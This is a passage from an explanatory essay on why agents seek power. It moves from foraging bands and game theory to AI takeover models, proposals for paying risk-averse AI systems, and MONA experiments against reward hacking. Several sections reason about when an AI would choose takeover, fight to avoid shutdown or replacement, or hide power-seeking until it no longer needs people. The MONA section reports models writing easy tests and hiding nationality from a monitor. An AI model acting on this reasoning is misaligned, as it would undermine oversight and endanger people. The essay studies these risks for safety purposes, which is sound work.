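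The first study excluded people without paid work and people in organisations with fewer than five employees. It would therefore miss anyone whose behaviour had driven them out of larger organisations, and anyone who ran a tiny firm tyrannically. Neither study examined whether disagreeable people keep power once they have it. Disagreeableness is also not the same as a narrow horizon, since an impulsive person and a patient schemer could get the same score.

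### How foraging bands treat bullies

Many small foraging bands have no police or courts, yet nobody in them can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that the members deliberately keep it that way by acting together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces some of the examples Boehm drew from reports on a wide range of small societies. A !Kung community in southern Africa might execute "extremely aggressive men". The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man, who they thought had strong magic, by handing him over to another people's vengeance party. In South America, a Yaruro chief died because he had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm notes that a whole community can easily kill someone who has no bodyguards. Among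 the Hadza of East Africa, one person can do it by stealth.

Killing is a last resort, and *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reviews milder methods. People ignore or disobey a bossy leader. When a hunter boasts about a kill, they mock both the hunter and the meat. They shun those who persist and occasionally expel them. Anyone who still feels bullied can move to another camp, which leaves the bully with fewer people to control. Mockery can come within minutes of a boast, so it could deter even someone with a very narrow horizon.

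These bands resist coercion much more than they resist influence. Cheng points out in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that even in the most egalitarian bands, people others see as successful have more say in important decisions, though they can't force anyone to obey. If Boehm is right, a bully who wants lasting influence in such a band would usually do better to become a good hunter and share the meat.

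But Boehm's examples don't show how often bullying fails, because they are all cases in which a community acted. We would also need to know how many domineering men got their way. Some of the executions he lists were for repeated murder, so they may be better evidence of how bands deal with violence than of how they deal with ambition.

In a more systematic study, Thomson and colleagues analysed 666 observations from the ethnographic records of four African foraging peoples. In three of the four, people formed coalitions to suppress attempts at domination. The fourth, which depended more on long-term investments and stored goods, used fewer methods of this kind. This may be because stored food gives a would-be ruler something to seize and makes it harder for everyone else to leave.

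The researchers chose African foragers partly because they are among the most egalitarian peoples known. When they first searched records from foragers around the world, the passages they examined described hierarchy more often than equality, though their search terms may partly explain this. Critics of Boehm's view, including Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, argue that many foragers in the distant past were settled and had marked differences in rank. Today's mobile bands often live on poor land beside farming societies, so they may be a bad guide to how most foragers once lived.

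Equality can also have causes other than the punishment of bullies. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) argues that equality rests largely on self-interest. People demand a share of others' food, pool risks and move away when it suits them. These habits would limit how much anyone could accumulate even if nobody tried to restrain the ambitious.

### Does holding power erode the skills that won it?

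According to Keltner's power paradox, people usually gain power by paying attention to others and being generous, but having power makes them more impulsive and self-centred. Even someone who rose through prestige may then start to act like a bully and lose the support that gave them their rank.

Anderson and colleagues' findings partly support the first half of this claim. Generous and caring behaviour at work correlated with power at 0.36. But intimidation also correlated with power, at 0.21, and disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as anyone else.

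The second half is harder to establish. Power may bring out traits people already have rather than change them. *Cheating at the Top* describes earlier research in which power led students to act selfishly if they already tended to keep track of what others owed them, but not if they tended to care about others' needs. The paper's own results also fit this view, since a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. But dishonesty is only one of the failings Keltner has in mind, so these results don't fully test the paradox.

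Many experiments on this question make people feel powerful for a few minutes, for example by asking them to remember a time when they controlled someone else. These experiments can't show that leaders lose their social skills over the years, or that they lose their positions as a result. Some well-known findings about power, including the claim that standing in an expansive posture raises testosterone, have also failed when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. Keltner didn't make that claim, but its failure is a reason for caution about small, brief experiments in this field. It is plausible that power erodes the social skills people used to gain it, but there is little evidence that this makes them lose it.

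If Keltner is right, the problem would affect patient leaders as well as short-sighted ones. Leaders who foresaw it could protect themselves, perhaps by keeping advisers willing to contradict them, but short-sighted leaders would not think to do so.

### When people cannot leave or complain

Students can complain to their instructor, employees can resign or sue, and foragers can move to another camp. These options make it less risky to resist a bully and limit what a bully can do. The studies therefore provide little evidence about prisons, violent gangs or dictatorships, where resisting may be fatal and leaving may be impossible. Even Boehm's bands, which have no formal law, differ from a dictatorship because their members can leave and a bully has no guards.

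Boehm's own examples show that aggressive men are harder to remove when others protect them. In societies where clans feud, killing such a man is risky because his relatives may take revenge, although his own clan can still execute him. A ruler with loyal guards is even harder to remove.

Formal authority can protect a bully in an ordinary workplace too. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Henry Ford II, who built up the Ford Motor Company between 1945 and 1980. He humiliated employees at will and reminded those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Employees could quit but had no power to vote him out. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich note that institutional power tends to bring out dominance, so the people best protected from the consequences of bullying may also be the most inclined to bully.

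According to *Rebels with a cause*, people are usually reluctant to follow dominant leaders voluntarily, but become more willing when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. A dominant leader who can prolong a conflict with outsiders may therefore delay resistance from the group.

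## When does a quick seizure of power last?

Rulers and conquerors often lose power because their victims recover, their rivals unite or their own supporters turn on them. All of these responses take time, so a quick seizure of power can last if others can no longer seriously harm the agent by the time they respond.

### What makes power hard to take back

In the coalition model, a newcomer with a strength of 13 had a decisive advantage over three people with a combined strength of 12. But an agent stronger than its rivals may not be stronger than the people it depends on, as Qin's rulers found when their own subjects rebelled.

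An agent that starts without a decisive advantage can acquire one if each gain helps it make the next. Suppose it begins with a strength of 30 against 70 for everyone else, and grows by 20% a month while the others grow by 5%. It overtakes them in the seventh month. If it doubles its strength every month instead, it overtakes them in the second. Opponents who need three months to agree on a response would be in time only in the slower case. Rome's conquests gave it soldiers for further conquests, but each round took years. Software that could copy itself onto stolen computers might need only hours per round.

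The agent can also kill, disarm or scatter the people who could retaliate, as Qin did with defeated armies. The usual drawback is that ruined victims produce nothing for the victor.

That drawback disappears if the agent no longer needs anyone's cooperation. No human ruler has reached this point, because rulers always need other people to grow food and guard them. Today's AI systems also depend on people for electricity and chips. But if an AI system could run and defend its own power stations and factories, nobody could bring it down by refusing to work.

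An AI that seized power might still have to worry about its own copies. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, notes that copies of one trained model might care about each other's resources as much as their own, or not at all. If they didn't care, each copy might gain by turning on the others, much like a dictator's generals.

An agent with short foresight probably won't create all these conditions itself, since that tends to take planning. Qin needed more than a century to do it. But the agent could find them already in place, for example if people had given an AI system control of their factories and weapons because it was cheaper than employing staff.

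### Who wants near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than that, so absolute power avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of power. In the example with ten outcomes, an agent that valued only one outcome could expect 0.25 from the power to promote an outcome and would get 1 from absolute power. An agent that disliked only one outcome could already get 1 by vetoing it, so absolute power would add nothing.

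Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by it, and some would take large risks to get it. If an agent rates its favourite outcome at 1, a failed bid for power at 0 and its present prospects at 0.2, it should gamble on any chance of success above 20%. If it rated its present prospects at 0.95, it would need a chance above 95%.

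The theory predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where even the most powerful agent can't hope to come close to absolute power. Seeking more power there is usually risky, and it rules out things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life.

Power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each could get any pizza by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the order. People have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

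### Why a patient rival may attack first

Two rivals may fight even though both know that fighting is wasteful. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how this can happen when one side is growing stronger. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong.

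Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 every year. If the declining country fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning the prize for good, but the war permanently destroys a sixth of the prize's value. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 0.5 a year to it. By next year its chance of winning will have dropped to 36%, and fighting will be worth only 0.3 a year. The rising country will then offer it 0.3 and no more. The most the rising country can offer now is the whole of this year's prize. The declining country's choices are worth

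- fighting: 0.5/(1−δ)
- accepting: 1 + 0.3δ/(1−δ)

It fights if δ is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which is an effective horizon of three and a half years.

| δ | Value of fighting | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 30.7 |

Patience favours seizing power here, so short-sighted agents are not the only ones who do it. The country with δ = 0.9 attacks, while the country with δ = 0.5 enjoys its good year and lets its rival overtake it. The declining and rising countries would both prefer a permanent division of 0.6 to 0.4 to a war, since the rising country could expect only 0.33 a year from fighting. But the declining country can't rely on such a deal, so attacking is its best available option and is not self-defeating.

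A slower decline makes peace easier to keep. If fighting would still be worth 0.45 a year to the declining country next year, and the rising country kept offering just enough to prevent a war, the declining country would attack only if its δ were above 0.91. The calculation also assumes that victory is final. If the loser could rebuild and return, attacking would be worth less.

An AI system that expects its developers to replace it soon is in much the same position as the declining country, because it will lose any chance of taking power once it is replaced. People may be in that position too, if AI systems become more capable every year.

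### When people have reason to strike first

Saklakov asks what people would do if they understood an AI system's incentives. The AI can cooperate or fight, and people can trust it or shut it down first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Both do well | The AI takes over, with disastrous results for people |
| People strike first | People lose the AI's work, and the AI gets nothing | Both suffer the costs of a conflict |

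If the AI would lose nothing on balance by taking over, people who know this have reason to strike first, and Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible. Peace is possible if the AI would lose by fighting, because then it has no reason to attack and people have no reason to give up its work.

The argument is sound when the AI would gain by fighting. When the AI is indifferent, peace is still an equilibrium in the usual sense, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But even a small suspicion that the AI will fight could lead people to shut it down. If they value peaceful use of the AI at 10, shutting it down at 4 and losing control of it at −100, they should shut it down if they think it is more than about 5% likely to fight.

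Suspicion can also start a conflict with an AI that would otherwise have stayed peaceful. In Saklakov's formulas, suppose an AI has δ = 0.9 and would have to give up 5 units of reward to take over. If it faces a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, it does better to wait. If nervous overseers raise the chance to 20%, waiting is worth 3.6 and taking over is worth 4, so the AI fights. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a similar danger, in which the mere possibility of an AI takeover gives others a reason to strike first.

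People may not be able to tell which kind of AI they have. Saklakov points out that checking an AI's incentives means working out its best plan with and without a takeover, which can take too much computation to be practical. People could therefore shut down a harmless system or trust a dangerous one. They may also disagree about what to do. A company that fears its competitors might keep running an AI that everyone else wants to shut down.

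### How an AI system would weigh a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more detailed account of the AI's side of this decision in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). An AI that makes plans, and cares about outcomes far enough ahead to take power and use it, would compare its best plan for taking over with its "best benign alternative", the best plan that doesn't involve a takeover. Its choice depends on

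- how satisfied it would be with the benign alternative,
- how much it would value the world it would control after a takeover,
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way, such as lying or killing,
- how likely it would be to succeed,
- how bad failure would be for it.

Carlsmith later illustrated the framework with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but if she succeeds, she will have to leave her normal life and hide in another country. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she would value the money while in hiding, how strongly she objects to stealing and how much she fears getting caught.

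To put this in symbols, let G be how much better a successful takeover would be than the benign alternative, after subtracting what the AI dislikes about the path. Let L be how much worse failure would be than that alternative, and q the chance of success. The AI should try if

qG > (1−q)L.

At even odds, the gain from success has to be larger than the loss from failure. If the probability of success, q, is 0.9, the gain only has to be larger than a ninth of the loss, and at q = 0.999 it only has to be larger than 1/999 of the loss.

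Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover, made by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumes that q is close to 1 and that the AI has many routes to power. If developers train it not to lie, for instance, it can find a route that doesn't count as lying by its own understanding of the word. Under these assumptions, almost any advantage of being in charge is enough to motivate a takeover.

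Without them, the answer depends much more on the AI's goal. Bostrom describes an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If it were already 99.9% sure that it had made one, a takeover could improve its chances by at most 0.1 percentage points, and even a 1% risk that people would respond by destroying the paperclip would outweigh that gain. The AI may also gain less from a takeover than it seems. Someone who would enjoy ruling a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want to rule it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. And an AI that needed help from other AIs with different goals would have to share whatever they won.

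One reader replied to the essay that the benign alternative would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because the AI's values would hardly overlap with ours. If failure would leave the AI no worse off, L is close to zero, and even a poor chance of success is worth taking. This objection seems right for an AI that people would otherwise shut down or retrain, but less clearly so for one that could earn money and spend it on its own goals.

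Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage, especially if AI progress is very fast, but thinks people may well be able to prevent this. Global vulnerability would be harder to avoid. Carlsmith uses this term for a situation where people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict those systems' options succeed. Many AI systems could together create this situation even if none had a decisive advantage alone.

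### Compromise or conquest

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argued that compromise would usually serve even a misaligned AI better than a violent takeover. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour, accumulate wealth lawfully and buy a huge number of them. A war would waste resources and might fail. Other AIs, even those that didn't care about people, would also have reason to resist a takeover that harmed their own goals. Barnett therefore expects any future war of conquest to set one mixed group of people and AIs against another, rather than all AIs against all people.

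Another commenter replied that these costs only show that takeover would not be easy, whereas Carlsmith's version of the classic argument assumes it would be. Barnett answered that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth attempting, because the benefits may shrink along with the costs. For example, suppose an AI could lawfully control 90% of the world's resources. A takeover with a 95% chance of success that destroyed a tenth of those resources would leave it with 85.5% on average. If it could lawfully control only half, the same takeover would be well worth attempting.

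Whether a takeover is worthwhile also depends on the AI's patience. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed and permanently raises the AI's share from 90% to 100%, but has a one-off cost equal to 20 years of the world's output. An AI with δ = 0.9 would gain about one year's output in present value and lose 20. The takeover is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.995. So a war that would be wasteful for most agents could be worthwhile for one that cares about the next thousand years.

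Barnett also argued that if having different values were enough to make powerful agents take over, we should have seen far more attempts. Most people don't share Barnett's values exactly, yet they haven't used violence to take away his power. But most people have roughly equal strength and live under laws that others enforce. When strength was very unequal, as when the United States expanded across North America, the stronger side often took what it wanted.

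The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned Barnett's focus on violence. He suggested that AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people submitted to them and willingly starved so that a robot economy could grow. Or they might bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, then build so many on the ocean floor that the oceans boiled. Barnett considered the factory example violent and unlawful, and thought most realistic cases of persuasion would be morally ambiguous. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs could lobby lawfully instead of bribing politicians, and that we don't normally call pollution violence.

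Barnett conceded that the argument doesn't cover a peaceful, lawful transfer of control. This gap is important because people have less reason to unite against a takeover that looks like ordinary business. The losses war brings are a reason to expect less war, but a patient AI could respond by looking for a way to take over with fewer losses.

### Making cooperation the better option

If AI systems attempt takeovers because they have nothing to lose, people could give them something to lose. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They compare relations between people and capable AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack before the other does. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when wronged. People and AIs could then make many small trades, and each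 side would lose the benefits of future trade by attacking.

The proposal works for the same reason that the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in repeated games, and it has the same limits. Trade must be worth more to the AI than what it could take by force, so the proposal gives less protection if human labour loses its value or the AI gains a decisive advantage. It could also create a new commitment problem. If AI systems became very rich, governments might be tempted to confiscate their property, and the AIs would have reason to act before that happened.

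*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes changing what AI systems want as well as what people offer them. An AI that is risk-neutral in resources, and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. If it thought people only 51% likely to keep their promise, they would have to offer 98%. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. In its main example, the value of w dollars to the AI is

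u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never exceeds 1, however large w is. The AI gets 0.98 from $394, so the rest of the universe could add only 0.02. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, the AI would choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of ruling the universe. The same formula gives the payments needed in other cases.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
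|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 90% | none is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 equals about 10 cents a day. A more impatient AI, which valued a payment half as much for each year of delay (δ = 0.5), would need only about 75 cents a day. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap compared with the value of its work. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying much more than the minimum, in case people misjudge how risk-averse an AI is or how much it trusts them. People could also pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned or to do safety research.

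People can promise small payments more credibly than half the universe, and they could build up a record of making them. But AI systems may still doubt the promise, since developers control most of the information these systems see and users often make them fake offers. Too much risk aversion would also cause problems, because an extremely risk-averse AI might choose a near-certain theft of $10 over working for a likely but uncertain $394.

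It is harder to know whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would hold when an AI had a real chance of taking over the world. Developers can't safely test this. They could train an AI on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000, but those stakes are still far from world domination. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. A misaligned AI might also pretend to be risk-averse during training. The proposal's defence is that risk aversion is simple and easy to reward accurately, so training may instil it even if the AI's other goals turn out wrong.

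Risk aversion could make some AI systems more dangerous. A risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people, because it carried a tiny risk of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore advises against making welfare-maximising AI systems risk-averse in this way, and favours systems that follow instructions within fixed limits.

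Payments also can't restrain an AI that is more confident of taking over than of getting paid. A risk-averse AI might accept its wages for years, then take over once success was nearly certain. The deal would then only delay the takeover, unless people used the time and the work they paid for to make later AI systems safe.

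## Would agents that want only power outcompete the rest?

Even if seeking power is a mistake for most agents, the ones that seek it could end up with most of the world's resources. In a long competition, the agents that grow fastest come out ahead, whether or not their growth serves any further goal. Agents that want power for its own sake might therefore replace agents that want other things, even if many of the power-seeking agents fail.

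### Why other values might disappear

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines rats on an island with more food than they can eat. They spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and more of its young survive. Suppose the sect starts as 1% of the population and each member leaves 5% more descendants per generation than an artist does. The sect will make up half of the population after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188, even if no rat dislikes art.

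Alexander thinks this can happen to almost any value. When people can give up something they care about for a competitive advantage, those who do so gain ground, and the rest have to follow or lose. Once everyone has followed, nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they gave up. Alexander calls this process Moloch, after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children.

Alexander lists four things that have held the process back. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that people can afford to be inefficient. Cruelty has physical limits, since starved workers get less done. Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. People can also agree on rules and enforce them. He expects technology to weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer wages that people will accept, but only until its owner can buy a machine that picks coffee more cheaply.

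In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of Moloch often confuse. One is collective self-defeat in Parfit's sense, as in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Better ways of making and checking agreements could solve this problem. The other arises when some agents want what the competition produces, and agreements help much less with it. Carlsmith's example is "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants happy people could agree not to waste galaxies on a race to colonise space, but a locust would refuse because it wants to consume the galaxies anyway.

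Burning galaxies might also help a locust win. Suppose it can travel 1% faster by using up every galaxy it reaches. If it sets out a year after its rivals, it will overtake them in about a century and reach every later galaxy first. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips could match this speed only by destroying its raw material.

How much other agents would lose depends on whether they could defend what they already held. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this. Where consumption brings no extra speed or strength, a locust only weakens itself by using up its resources, so selection would favour agents that save.

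### Copying the power-seeker

An agent with other goals may be able to do whatever a power-seeker does and use the power it gains for those goals later. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), applies this idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much influence, and they could decide later how to use it.

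Suppose an AI that wants only power controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy its strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people should keep 99%. If the AI makes money by trading, for instance, people can have their own AI systems make similar trades and keep the profits.

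An agent must be patient to copy a pure power-seeker's strategy. Suppose invested resources grow by 10% per step, and an agent with discount factor δ values each paperclip equally. It will put off making paperclips if 1.1δ is greater than 1, that is, if δ is above about 0.91. An agent with δ = 0.95 will invest everything for as long as this growth continues, as a pure power-seeker would. An agent with δ = 0.8 will make its paperclips at once and stop competing for power. An agent whose goals have a deadline will also stop competing, because, as Carlsmith points out in an earlier essay, it cares about power only until then.

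An agent that enjoys holding power doesn't need patience to build up resources, because having them satisfies it while they grow. If early AI systems are short-sighted, competition might favour those that like power for its own sake. Competition might favour good planners, whatever their final goals, if later systems plan well and care about the distant future.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith lists several advantages that an agent with good values might be unable or unwilling to copy.

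| What a rival might do | Why the good agent may not copy it |
|---|---|
| Burn resources for speed | It wants to use them for something else |
| Lie, cheat or steal | It has moral rules against doing so |
| Use methods that involve suffering or tyranny | It wants to prevent these things |
| Leave people unprotected | It has to keep fragile human beings alive |
| Build successors without controlling their values | It wants its own values to last |
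| Win people over to an easily spread ideology | Its own values may be harder to sell |
| Act without much thought | It wants to avoid mistakes, including moral ones |

Christiano adds that a minority can sometimes use threats that a majority can't. Agents with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. Agents with the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat.

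People also care about the present. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of that spending. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, and thinks a majority might recover some of the influence it lost, perhaps by taxing savers.

He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He also notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without doing the same thing itself. Both this point and the symmetry argument depend on the power-seekers starting out as a minority.

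An audience member at Carlsmith's talk objected that bad agents may have handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that picking locusts as the rival was slightly unfair, because real competition may never produce agents with exactly those values. Competition could still push agents toward those values if each one that comes to value money or influence for its own sake gains a small advantage. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The success of liberal societies is some evidence that decent values can compete, but Carlsmith notes that this evidence covers only about a hundred years.

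### Why cooperators might win

Agents that trade, specialise and trust each other can do things that none of them could do alone, and they can devote less to protecting themselves. Some people who work on AI safety find support for this in biology. Social insects and humans have an unusually large total mass for animals of their size, and both cooperate in enormous numbers. Ants do this with hardly any ability to plan. But many ants also fight neighbouring colonies to the death, so cooperation inside a group can help the group gain power over outsiders.

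Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness can win if people are about 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. Whether that is enough depends on the costs. Suppose 100 fish farms share a lake, and each farm's waste costs every farm $10 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste would save the farms $1,000 a month in total, but only $10 of that would go to the farmer who buys it. A farmer who counts other people's losses at 5% of his own would value the filter at about $60 a month, so he would buy it at $50 a month but not at $300. A completely selfish neighbour could instead spend the $50 on expanding his farm. A little altruism can solve some of these problems, but altruists may still lose ground unless others penalise free-riders.

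A similar disagreement exists over whether AI systems would be even slightly nice to people. Some expect selection to remove any concern for people, because systems that spend everything on growth will leave more successors. Others reply that a little kindness takes almost no resources. If one system spends a millionth of its resources on people in each generation and an otherwise identical rival spends nothing, the first will take about 700,000 generations to fall to half the rival's size. If it spends 1%, that will take about 69 generations. But if AI systems raced to build so many factories that the oceans boiled, keeping people alive would require huge shelters, and a millionth of a system's resources might not be enough to build them.

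One participant doubted that selection favours agents that seek long-run power, because an agent first has to survive the short term, and what helps it survive may not bring power later. Rank in a group is also worth having only because most members cooperate. People live together because others are mostly good company, and if everyone schemed to reach the top, there would be little of the group left to lead.

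This argument limits how common power-seekers can become, much as extortioners do worse when they mostly meet each other, but it doesn't show that power-seekers disappear. The reply in the debate was that an agent that cared about long-run power would understand this, so it would protect its short-term survival and cooperate for as long as cooperation helped it.

### Competition inside groups and between them

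Defectors can multiply faster than cooperators in every group while cooperators still become more common overall. Suppose two groups have 100 members each. All members of a group multiply faster when more of them cooperate, but cooperators multiply more slowly than defectors in the same group. If x is the share of cooperators in a group, defectors multiply by 1 + x each round and cooperators by 0.9 + x.

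| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, start | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First group, after one round | 136 | 36 | 79% |
| Second group, start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second group, after one round | 22 | 96 | 19% |
| Both groups, start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after one round | 158 | 132 | 54% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the first group grows much faster. If the groups never mix or split, the overall share rises to about 69% after seven rounds and then starts to fall, because by then nearly everyone belongs to the first group, where defectors are still gaining. Cooperators can keep their lead only if something renews the differences between groups, for example if they leave to found new groups together or expel the defectors.

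In a passage that Scientific American quotes, the biologists E. O. Wilson and David Sloan Wilson describe this conflict as a general rule, that adaptation at any level "tends to be undermined by natural selection at lower levels". In experiments, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria in a liquid soon use up the oxygen except near the surface. Some mutants then produce a sticky substance that holds a floating mat together. Producing the substance slows growth, so bacteria that live in the mat without producing it multiply faster. If they become too common, the mat sinks and they sink with it. Their success is self-defeating, much like that of a bandit who robs a village until nobody plants.

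Turchin, in *For the Good of the Species*, argues that selection between groups is important but acknowledges that many evolutionary scientists still reject this view. The arithmetic in the table is correct, but real groups may mix too much, or replace each other too slowly, for the effect to matter.

The balance can also change over time. In a story from *Moloch and multi-level selection*, the cooperative Athenians defeat the Spartans, whose generals can't agree on a plan. The Athenians then go a thousand years without any selection for fierceness, and when the Macedonians invade, cooperation isn't enough to save them. So whether cooperators last depends heavily on how quickly groups compete with each other relative to how quickly defectors spread within them.

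### Who can end the competition?

Selection takes time, and one agent or alliance might end it early by gaining a decisive advantage. It could then prevent rivals from arising, and its values would prevail even if they would have lost a longer contest. Alexander hopes for something like this, a "Gardener" with power over the whole universe that protects what people value. He compares this with monarchy because, he argues, a monarch has already won every competition. But past kings and dictators had not won every competition, because their guards and officials could still turn on them.

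Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents or restrictions on expansion and weapons. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant or end growth and learning. The enforcers would also have to prevent conflict among themselves and stop their own values from drifting. A civilisation that limited competition in this way would probably lose to an alien one that hadn't, although Carlsmith suspects that life is too rare for them to meet.

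Agents could also end the competition by agreement. Very capable AI systems would probably find a way eventually to avoid wasting resources on a race none of them wanted. But by then, many generations of selection might already have shaped what those systems wanted. Agents that wanted only power could also join the agreement if it gave them more than they could expect from fighting.

An agent that wants only power and plans far ahead therefore has reason to trade, keep its promises and help punish cheats while it depends on others. A more patient agent would wait for better odds before grabbing, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma where a grab might cripple the victim. Until then, it might behave much like an agent that valued cooperation for its own sake, and others might not discover the difference until it no longer needed them.

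## Do short-sighted AI systems seek power, and can they do harm even if they fail?

Many AI systems learn from tasks that last minutes or hours, and they may pursue little beyond the current task. A more patient system might hide for years that it seeks power. Whether short-sighted systems seek power depends mostly on what their training rewarded, and any lasting harm they do also depends on what they leave behind when they finish or fail.

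### How training sets the horizon

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. An episode is one complete attempt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an episode also makes the system more likely to repeat the earlier actions that led to it. A chess program that sacrifices a bishop and goes on to win becomes more likely to make that sacrifice again. Training can therefore teach a system to give something up now for a gain later in the same episode.

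Training does much less to determine what the system will want to happen after the episode ends. Suppose a system practises repairing software for an hour at a time. It might come to care only about passing the tests within the hour, or about the software working for years. Both versions would earn the same reward, so the developers could not tell them apart by their scores.

Developers can shorten the horizon by ending episodes sooner, lowering the discount factor, or ignoring rewards beyond a certain number of steps. A cut-off is stricter than a discount. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 10,000 that is ten steps away still counts for nearly 10, whereas a cut-off at five steps excludes it entirely. But customers want agents that can finish long jobs, which gives companies a reason to lengthen the horizon instead.

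### Rewarding each step for its promise

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to get useful long-term work from an agent trained to look only one step ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, an overseer predicts how much that action will help with the rest of the task, and the agent receives the prediction as its reward. What happens later doesn't affect that reward, so the agent learns as if δ were 0 and the overseer provides the foresight.

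The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then cheating. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary training in three settings.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct and a larger one if its program passed them, but none for making the tests thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well with programs that failed a separate, better set of tests. With MONA, the reward for passing never influenced how the model wrote its tests. The model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

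In the second setting, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewrite. In the researchers' made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher submitted otherwise identical applications, with expenses almost as high as their income. The model's rewrite called the Welsh teacher's debt ratio very low but warned that the English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped nationalities and left everything else the same, this model's decisions became much less accurate, while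 the MONA model's accuracy hardly changed.

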